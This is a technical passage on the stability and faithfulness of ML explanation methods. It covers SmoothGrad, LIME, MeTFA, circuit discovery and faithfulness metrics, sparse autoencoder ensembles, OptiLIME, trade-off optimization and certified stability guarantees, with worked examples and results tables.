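The average of several models' gradients is the gradient of their average, called the *ensemble*. SmoothGrad relies on the same identity, with shifted copies of one model in place of separate models. The identity fails for maps that ignore signs. If one model computes $x$ and another $-x$, the ensemble always outputs 0, so its gradient is 0, but the average of the two absolute gradients is 1. The identity also fails for Grad-CAM, which multiplies gradients by activations inside each network.

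### Averaging over retrained networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet18 image classifiers on Imagenette, changing only the random choices in training. The networks all had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%, but their gradient maps differed greatly. For a photograph of a golf ball, one network's map highlighted an area that barely overlapped with the area highlighted in the average map.

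A signal-to-noise ratio summarizes this variation by dividing the length of the mean map by the length of the map of standard deviations. A ratio below 1 means the variation between networks is larger than what their maps have in common. The table gives average ratios on Imagenette. The SHAP method credits each input feature with its average contribution across many combinations of features.

| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
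|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Raw gradient | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The random error in an average of $n$ maps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Averaging 50 networks therefore raises the ratio of the mean map's length to the random error about sevenfold, from 0.59 to about 4.2 for the raw gradient on ResNet18. This makes the average reproducible but doesn't bring it closer to any one network's map. The standard deviation between networks is still about 1.7 times as long as the mean map. If the differences involve many pixels, a single network's map typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the mean, even when the mean is taken over a thousand networks.

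Woerl and colleagues accept this because they want to learn about the data rather than a particular classifier. For that purpose, (½, ½) is a reasonable summary of the two equally informative temperature sensors, but it would mislead someone investigating why model A failed.

Some of the variation may also reflect real differences between the networks. Woerl and colleagues suggest that the networks partly use different features of the same class, in which case a single map could be accurate for its network but would give an incomplete account of the data. They also suggest that SHAP may have the lowest ratio because it picks out the specific features each network uses. If so, the least repeatable method in the table could be one of the more faithful. The average also keeps any bias that all the networks share, such as one from their architecture.

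Ye and Farnia present smoothing as an alternative that requires less computation, since it needs only one trained network. The table's results for integrated gradients on Imagenette don't support smoothing as an alternative. On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised the ResNet18 ratio slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Woerl and colleagues calculated the smoothed figures from only 50 images, so small differences mean little.

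### Averaging over methods

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same network, and averaging their scores is one way to settle the matter. If $M$ methods give a pixel the scores $e_1, \dots, e_M$, with mean $\bar e$, and the right score is $t$, then

$$(\bar e - t)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(e_m - t)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(e_m - \bar e)^2$$

The squared error of the methods' average score equals their average squared error minus the variance of their scores. Averaging is therefore never worse, in expected squared error, than picking a method at random, and it helps most when the methods disagree. If the right score is 10, three methods that give 6, 8 and 13 have an average of 9, which is off by 1. Three methods that give 13, 14 and 15 agree more closely, but their average is 14, which is off by 4.

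Explanation methods can easily share errors like this. Guided Grad-CAM contains the whole Guided Backprop map, so a consensus between the two would trace an object's outline even for a network with random weights. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) cites a proof by Agarwal and colleagues that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME converge to the same explanation. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond what either method provides alone.

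Averaging two explanations that are accurate for different purposes can also produce one that is accurate for neither. For the function $x + 0.1\sin(20x)$ at $x = 0$, the raw gradient of 3 closely predicts the change over a step of 0.01, and a heavily smoothed gradient of 1 closely predicts the change over a step of 1. Their average, 2, underestimates the change over the short step by a third and overestimates the change over the long one by more than 80%. Before averaging two methods, a user needs to check that both estimate the same quantity.

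### Noisy inputs and a test of significance

SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy copies of an image without reporting how much they varied. *Is your explanation stable?* introduces the Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA), which runs an explanation method on several noisy copies and uses a statistical test to check whether each pixel's median score is above a threshold.

If the median were exactly at the threshold, each copy would have a 50% chance of scoring the pixel above it. Nine or more of ten copies would do so only 1.1% of the time, so nine high scores are enough to call the pixel significantly important at the usual 5% level. Eight are not enough, because eight or more would occur 5.5% of the time. A two-sided version calculates a confidence interval for the median and averages only the scores inside it. For gradients on a ResNet50, the resulting maps had a standard deviation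 2% to 11% lower than SmoothGrad's.

The paper measured faithfulness on 1,000 images by adding a map's highest-scoring pixels to a blank image and removing them from the original. A map does well if the class score rises quickly as pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed. The "robust" version repeats the test on noisy copies of the image but keeps the same map. RISE hides random parts of the image, ScoreCAM combines a network's activation maps, and IGOS searches for a small region that matters most.

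| Method | Ordinary score, before and after MeTFA | Robust score, before and after MeTFA |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.466 to 0.433 | 0.539 to 0.864 |
| RISE | 0.401 to 0.374 | 0.378 to 0.846 |
| IGOS | 0.236 to 0.277 | 0.251 to 0.281 |

The robust test favours MeTFA because MeTFA builds its map from noisy copies of the image, even though the test used a different kind of noise. ScoreCAM and RISE lost about 7% of their ordinary scores, and the paper suggests this may be because the original maps fit fragile features of the image. If the network used a fragile feature to classify that image, a map that leaves it out is less faithful for that image, though it may describe similar images better.

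The test works well for removing highlights that appear and disappear with the noise. One experiment used it to find which surroundings a street-scene model needed to outline objects. MeTFA discarded 98% of the surroundings that the original explanation had highlighted for trees, and 92% for cars. For riders it kept 40%, which is plausible because a bicycle helps to identify a rider. The remaining regions preserved more than 99% of the model's outlines.

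A significant pixel is one that the explanation method reliably scores highly, which doesn't mean that the network uses it. Even an edge detector, which ignores the network, would easily produce significant pixels. Taking the median at each pixel can also erase real effects. If three noisy copies give the maps (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every pixel's median is 0, although each map marks one pixel as important.

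### Pooling prompts into one circuit

Researchers find circuits by averaging each connection's score over many prompts, and the average can hide differences between the prompts. A connection that scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.5, which may be enough to include it in the circuit for every prompt. A connection that scores 1 on only 5% of prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.05 and will probably be left out.

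Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested prompts that require different mechanisms. They combined sums such as "10 + 50 =" with *entity binding* prompts, which say what several boxes contain and ask about one of them. They kept the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than a baseline with no circuit.

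| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on sums | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each separate task failed on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit did well on both. It was largely a combination of the two. Of its connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the sums circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither, so more than half of the mixed circuit may be irrelevant to a given sum. Its high faithfulness score doesn't show that it is a single mechanism.

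Circuits can also fail to transfer between variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Only one of the two circuits transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 on recalling the eighth.

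One proposed remedy is to group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then find a separate circuit for each group. The grouping completely separated prompts from different tasks. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the new circuits separated the variants clearly in four and weakly in one. Random grouping produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

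*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) avoids averaging. It traces a circuit for every prompt in indirect object identification, a task where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The circuits clustered by prompt format. To represent each cluster, the paper picks the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. In the two-sensor example, this rule would return A or B, which would describe one of the actual models but not the other.

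### Faithful on average

Faithfulness scores for circuits are also averages, and they depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2023. Wang and colleagues replaced whole components outside the circuit with average values and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name.

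Replacing individual connections instead raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100%. When whole components were replaced, taking the replacement values from another prompt lowered it. The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging over prompts. If the full model's preference for the correct name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both, the circuit recovers 50% and 200%, an average of 125%. But dividing the circuit's average preference of 2 by the model's average of 2.5 gives 80%.

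The scores also varied widely between prompts, and some were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend also reporting the worst case.

The choice of replacement value can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm is fully known. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt has no effect, so the connection looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, which makes the connection look essential. Both results are right because the circuit has a different task in each test.

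### Several circuits for one behaviour

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from redrawn prompt sets using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections.

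Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With the fast approximations that researchers use in practice, it often exceeded the mean.

The approximation's settings mattered even more than the prompts. For the "greater-than" task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings of one method produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections, and the reported index of 0.086 implies that they shared only 3. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so error rate doesn't distinguish them.

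More prompts would reduce the sampling noise, but they would not help if several circuits are equally correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this can happen. They trained a network small enough to check every possible circuit, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each had, on average, 535.8 valid interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

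Larger networks had more valid explanations, and training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. These networks are far simpler than a language model, so the counts may not carry over. But the researchers still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

A consensus across runs can fail badly when a model has redundant connections. Suppose the model sends the same signal along two connections and either one is enough. If half the runs pick one and half pick the other, a rule that keeps only connections found in more than half the runs will keep neither, and the resulting circuit won't work. Lowering the threshold to 40% keeps both, so the circuit works, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the model needs both.

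### Combining sparse autoencoders

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs in two ways. *Naive bagging* trains them from different seeds and averages their reconstructions. *Boosting* trains them in sequence, each on the part of the activation the earlier ones did not reconstruct, and sums their reconstructions.

Both methods combine the SAEs' outputs rather than averaging their features. Gadgil and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to putting all the features into one large dictionary, with their activations divided by eight in the case of bagging. They therefore compared the ensembles with a single larger SAE with the same total number of features. Stability is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest match in four other runs.

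| Model | Measure | Larger SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Variance explained | 94.6% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| | Stability | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-160M | Variance explained | 98.7% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| | Stability | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2-2B | Variance explained | 94.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| | Stability | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Bagging was the most stable on all three models but explained less variance than the larger SAE on two of them. Boosting gave the best reconstructions and was nearly as stable as bagging. These results fit the error formula for averages. Bagging cancels errors that differ between seeds but leaves those that all eight SAEs share, such as shrinkage from an L1 penalty, while boosting trains new SAEs on the remaining error.

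The stability scores for bagging can be misleading. Bagging doesn't change the individual SAEs, so their features are no more reproducible. But each feature's closest match is chosen from 32 other SAEs instead of 4, which raises the score automatically.

Bagging also keeps near-copies of the same feature. To remove gender cues from a profession classifier, Gadgil and colleagues deleted the 20 features most related to gender. None of the methods removed much of the bias. On a scale where 1 is complete success, the scores for telling professors from nurses were 0.021 with bagging, 0.047 with the larger SAE and 0.066 with boosting. They suggest that bagging did worst because more than 20 similar features carried the information.

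### When an average needs its spread

If an organization deploys an ensemble and explains it with the average of its members' gradients, it doesn't need to report the spread, because the average is the ensemble's exact gradient. If the variation comes only from a tool's random seed, it is enough to report the average and its standard error, which shrinks with more runs.

When the variation comes from different networks or prompts, the average should be reported with its standard deviation. More runs shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, so reporting only the standard error would make the individual networks look far more alike than they are. With 50 networks, the standard error is about a seventh of the standard deviation.

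Even with a standard deviation for each input, an averaged explanation doesn't show which inputs the models use together. In the two-sensor example, each sensor has a mean score of ½ and a standard deviation of ½. These figures would be the same if each model used or ignored each sensor independently with equal probability, but then a quarter of the models would use neither sensor and a quarter would use both. Only the individual explanations show that every model uses exactly one. It is therefore better to publish a few of them, or one from each cluster, than a map of standard deviations alone.

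Méloux and colleagues recommend that circuit studies redraw the prompts at least 100 times and report the average Jaccard index and the variation in the error rate. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8, well above the 0.56 they measured. They also recommend repeating the search with different replacement values and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

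## Choosing how much to stabilize an explanation

Most stabilizing steps have a setting that controls their strength, such as the noise width in SmoothGrad or the penalty on a probe, and users often leave it at the default. Several methods instead let the user specify how much faithfulness to give up for stability, then search for an explanation that meets the request. The result depends on how each method defines stability and faithfulness.

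### More samples or a wider neighbourhood

Two of LIME's settings make its output steadier, for different reasons. The linear function $g$ that LIME fits to the model's outputs $f(z)$ on altered copies $z$ of the input $x$ minimizes

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original, and $\sigma$ is the *kernel width*. A copy at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. The width therefore determines the size of the neighbourhood that the explanation describes, while the number of copies determines how precisely LIME estimates the explanation.

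*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and said these weights made it "fairly robust to sampling noise". Later tests found it less stable. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, asking for the five most important input features each time, and only three features appeared consistently. The paper attributes this to the random copies and to the sparsity penalty that selects the features, which makes spurious choices more likely. For classifiers of film reviews, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that with fewer than about 4,000 copies, slightly changing the number of copies produced very different explanations.

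Using more copies reduces the sampling error in LIME's coefficients. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove for linear models that this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many copies. Each copy requires a run of the model, which *BayLIME* (2020) identifies as the main computational burden. Ribeiro and colleagues took around 10 minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image classifier, so halving the error would have taken about 40 minutes. *S-LIME* saves computation by adding copies only until the selection of features is stable.

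As the number of perturbed copies grows, LIME's coefficients approach values that depend on the kernel width, so adding copies cannot correct a badly chosen width. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove this dependence for LIME's default procedure on tables of numbers and almost any model with bounded outputs.

Their earlier paper applies LIME to the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, in which both features matter equally. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1. With a kernel width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappears.

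This happens because LIME simplifies tabular data by dividing each feature's range into four bins and recording only whether a copy falls in the same bin as the original. The coefficient for $x_2$ therefore measures the difference between the model's output for copies inside the bin and its output for copies outside. At a width of 0.53, the weighted average of $x_2$ happens to be the same in both groups, so $x_2$ seems to have no effect. Drawing more copies would only make the estimated coefficient vary less around zero.

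The bins also create stability that doesn't come from the model. In the default procedure, all inputs in the same combination of bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. If one bin covers ages 50 to 60, a 51-year-old and an otherwise identical 59-year-old get the same explanation even if the model's predictions for them differ sharply, while a 61-year-old may get a quite different one.

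A narrower kernel is not always more faithful, either. On a dataset about wine, *s-LIME* (2022) found that changing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the input features, but a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero. With a kernel this narrow, only copies in the same bins as the original have much weight, so LIME has nothing to compare them to. *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice of width as unsettled.

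### Requesting a level of fit

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, propose searching for the kernel width. They measure faithfulness by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's output over the weighted copies that the linear function reproduces. They measure stability by rerunning LIME and testing statistically whether its coefficients agree. On a toy model with one input feature, widening the kernel made the coefficients more stable but lowered $R^2$. The user therefore sets a value of $R^2$, and OptiLIME looks for the largest width that achieves it.

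Visani and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 clinical measurements, requesting an $R^2$ of 0.9. For a 65-year-old, another year of age added 3.56 points to the predicted risk, compared with 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The 49-year-old's explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach the same fit and was less stable, probably because the model is more curved near that patient. The user can accept the lower stability or request a looser fit. They warn that a looser fit makes the explanation more global, because it averages over many local differences.

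They also object to LIME's default ridge penalty. The penalty helps when data are noisy, but LIME's data are exact outputs of the model, so it only distorts the coefficients. The distortion is worst for narrow kernels, where the copies have so little total weight that the penalty dominates the fit. With 5,000 copies and the default width, Garreau and von Luxburg found practically no difference between ridge regression and ordinary least squares.

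OptiLIME assumes that $R^2$ falls as the kernel widens, but this is false for some models, such as $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$. The table shows the best linear fit to $f$ around $x = 0$, where the true slope is 3, using Gaussian weights of standard deviation $s$ and no bins.

| Width $s$ | Fitted slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.064 | 1.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.212 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
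| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

As the neighbourhood widens, the linear fit gets worse and then improves, because over a wide enough range the function looks like a straight line. Two different widths therefore give an $R^2$ of 0.9, with slopes of 1.88 and 1.00. The two scores are not directly comparable, since each width tests the line on a different neighbourhood. A high $R^2$ shows that the line fits the neighbourhood, but someone still has to decide which neighbourhood matters.

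### Optimizing several properties at once

LIME and SmoothGrad control their balance of properties only indirectly, through a width. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, instead treat the scores themselves as the unknowns. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, they look for explanations $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that minimize a weighted sum of four losses:

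| Property | Loss |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | $\sum_n \lVert w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\rVert^2$ |
| Robustness | $\sum_{n,n'} S_{nn'}\,\lVert w_n - w_{n'}\rVert^2$ |
| Smoothness | $\sum_n \sum_{d,d'} \tilde S_{dd'}\,(w_{n,d} - w_{n,d'})^2$ |
| Complexity | $\sum_n \lVert w_n\rVert_1$ |

Faithfulness here means closeness to the raw gradient. Robustness means that similar inputs have similar explanations, where $S_{nn'}$ measures how similar two inputs are. Smoothness means that within a single explanation, related input features, such as neighbouring pixels, have similar scores. The complexity loss is the sum of the absolute scores, and minimizing it pushes many of them to zero. The user gives each loss a weight $\lambda$, and standard optimization methods find the explanations that minimize the weighted sum. The framework also allows other definitions, such as using the largest difference between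 explanations instead of the average.

Two inputs whose gradients are 3 and −1 show how the weights work. With all the weight on faithfulness, the explanations are 3 and −1. If robustness gets a weight of 0.1 and faithfulness 0.9, they move to 2.38 and −0.38. Equal weights give 1.4 and 0.6, and with all the weight on robustness any constant is optimal. (These figures set the similarity to 1 and count the pair in both orders, as the formula does.)

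The same weights can balance the losses differently depending on the number of inputs and the scale of the model's outputs. Equal weights leave 20% of each gradient's difference from the average in this two-input example, but would leave only 0.5% with 100 inputs, because the robustness loss sums over many more pairs. If the model's outputs were ten times as large, the complexity loss would grow tenfold and the other losses a hundredfold.

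Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with SmoothGrad and LIME on simple functions of three variables. Increasing SmoothGrad's noise width reduced faithfulness and left robustness unchanged on a sum of cubes, and could make both worse on a sum of exponentials. The researchers had expected a larger width to make SmoothGrad more robust and less faithful.

Both results follow from the formula for SmoothGrad. The gradient of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, and averaging it over noise of width $s$ gives $3x^2 + 3s^2$. Every explanation moves away from the gradient by the same amount, so the differences between explanations stay the same. For $e^x$, smoothing multiplies the gradient by $e^{s^2/2}$. With $s = 1$ this factor is 1.65, which moves the explanations further from the gradient and from each other. Smoothing stabilizes a gradient by averaging out its fluctuations, and the gradients of these two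 functions don't fluctuate.

These are clear counterexamples to the idea that more smoothing always increases stability, though trained image classifiers are much rougher functions. The experiments also set every similarity to 1, so the robustness loss weighted pairs of inputs from opposite ends of the range as heavily as neighbouring pairs. The evidence about LIME is weaker because the paper's formula has no intercept, which forces the fitted line through the origin. For $x^3$ at $x = 2$, a narrow neighbourhood would then give a slope of about 4, when the true slope is 12. This error would not occur with standard LIME without bins.

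The method can also explain new inputs by treating known gradients as noisy observations of a smoother explanation function. As the number of reference images grew, the combined loss on 1,000 ImageNet photographs approached that of joint optimization. In a visual example, SmoothGrad's maps still varied from pixel to pixel, while Tadesse and colleagues could adjust robustness and smoothness separately.

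### Guarantees about the prediction

Other methods certify explanations, but "stability" means something different there. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) consider explanations that select a set of input features, such as the quarter of an image's patches ranked most important. They hide the rest of the image and record the model's prediction. The explanation is stable if the prediction stays the same when any of the hidden patches reappear.

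In one example, the selected patches alone led a vision transformer to predict "goldfish" with 96% confidence. Revealing one more patch changed the prediction to "axolotl". If 16 of an image's 64 patches are selected, the other 48 can be revealed in $2^{48}$ (about 281 trillion) combinations, which is too many to test.

*Multiplicative smoothing* makes a proof possible by changing the classifier. It keeps each patch with probability $\lambda$, hides the others, and averages the original classifier's outputs over many such masks. A newly revealed patch can affect only the masks that keep it, a fraction $\lambda$ of the total, so it moves any class probability by at most $\lambda$. The leading class can lose $\lambda$ while the runner-up gains $\lambda$. The prediction therefore survives any addition of up to

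$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

patches, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes. If these are 0.85 and 0.05 and $\lambda$ is 1/8, then $r$ is 3.2, which guarantees the prediction for three extra patches. With $\lambda = 1/4$ and the same probabilities, the guarantee covers one. Above $\lambda = 1/2$ it can't cover any.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. One patch can still change the original classifier's prediction, so the guarantee is useful only to someone who deploys the smoothed version. When $\lambda$ is 1/8, the smoothed version uses only an eighth of the image at a time, and accuracy falls as $\lambda$ decreases. Xue and colleagues found that the loss was especially pronounced for ResNet50 and smaller for transformers.

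Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid changing the classifier by asking how often the prediction holds. Their *soft stability* rate is

$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[f(x \odot \alpha') \text{ and } f(x \odot \alpha) \text{ give the same class}\big]$$

where $\alpha$ marks the selected input features, $x \odot \alpha$ is the input with all others hidden, and $\alpha'$ is a random choice among all selections that add up to $r$ features to $\alpha$. To estimate the rate within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to test

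$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random additions. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is 150, however many input features there are. An error of 0.01 would require about 15,000.

An explanation can have a high soft stability rate despite a serious weakness. Jin and colleagues divide images into 196 patches and select 49, leaving 147 hidden. Suppose adding one particular hidden patch always changes the prediction. Of the 10,879 ways to add at most two patches, only 147 include it, so the soft stability rate is still 98.6%. Under the original definition, this explanation would be unstable, since adding that patch alone changes the prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical guarantee may not be enough when the stakes are high.

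The rate does distinguish between explanation methods on images. Across 2,000 ImageNet photographs, selections from LIME and SHAP had higher rates than those from integrated gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four methods had higher rates than random selections. The methods were harder to tell apart by this rate on tweets classified by the language model RoBERTa.

Soft stability does not require smoothing, but mild smoothing often improved it. Keeping each input feature with a probability $\lambda$ of at least 0.5 generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for ResNets, and reduced accuracy much less than the heavy smoothing that the older certificates need. A theorem partly explains this. If a bound based on how the input features interact guarantees the original classifier a rate of at least $1 - q$, the smoothed classifier's rate is at least $1 - \lambda q$. With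 $q = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the guaranteed rate rises from 60% to 80%. However, the theorem assumes that the margin between classes stays the same, but smoothing can shrink that margin. The experiment on mild smoothing also used random selections of features as explanations, so the improvement came from the classifier and not from better explanations.

Neither guarantee limits how much the explanation changes. A tool could select different patches with every random seed, and each selection could still preserve the prediction. Any selection would score perfectly on a classifier that gives every image the same label. These certificates come closer to measuring one kind of faithfulness, whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction, than stability in the sense of reproducible explanations.

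### Matching the choice to the use

Ye and Farnia's distinction between debugging a network and learning about the world also applies to these settings. For someone debugging one network's error, taking more samples in LIME helps because it removes only the tool's own noise. A wider kernel is justified if the user is asking about a larger change to the input. The user can check the explanation by making that change and running the network again. Agreement with retrained networks is irrelevant because the error may come from a quirk unique to that network.

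A researcher who wants to learn about a disease from X-rays could accept smoothing that makes each map less faithful to its own network, if it makes the maps of different networks agree. But the highlighted regions should also help to predict the disease in new patients.

Tadesse and colleagues collect evidence from user studies that needs differ by task. People did better with faithful explanations, even complex ones, when auditing a model for compliance, and with robust explanations when reasoning about what the model would do in new cases. The evidence on detecting bias is less clear. In their summary of the studies, Tadesse and colleagues rank smoothness above faithfulness for this task, but in their closing discussion they call a more faithful and less compact explanation essential. The first statement compares faithfulness with smoothness and the second compares it with compactness,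 so neither ranks all three.

Even when the explanation's purpose is clear, tuning requires a measure of faithfulness, and the choice of measure can determine the result in advance. Closeness to the raw gradient always favours no smoothing, while infidelity under Gaussian noise favours SmoothGrad. OptiLIME's $R^2$ can favour two kernel widths at once.

As a partial safeguard, a user can tune on one measure and check the result with another that fails in different ways, much as Emneby and colleagues chose ridge penalties by intervention and compared the resulting directions with those from DAS. A user can also compute the explanation at several defensible settings. If the same input features rank highest each time, the dispute over measures hardly affects the conclusion. If their order changes, as it did on the wine data, the ranking means little unless the user reports the width with it.
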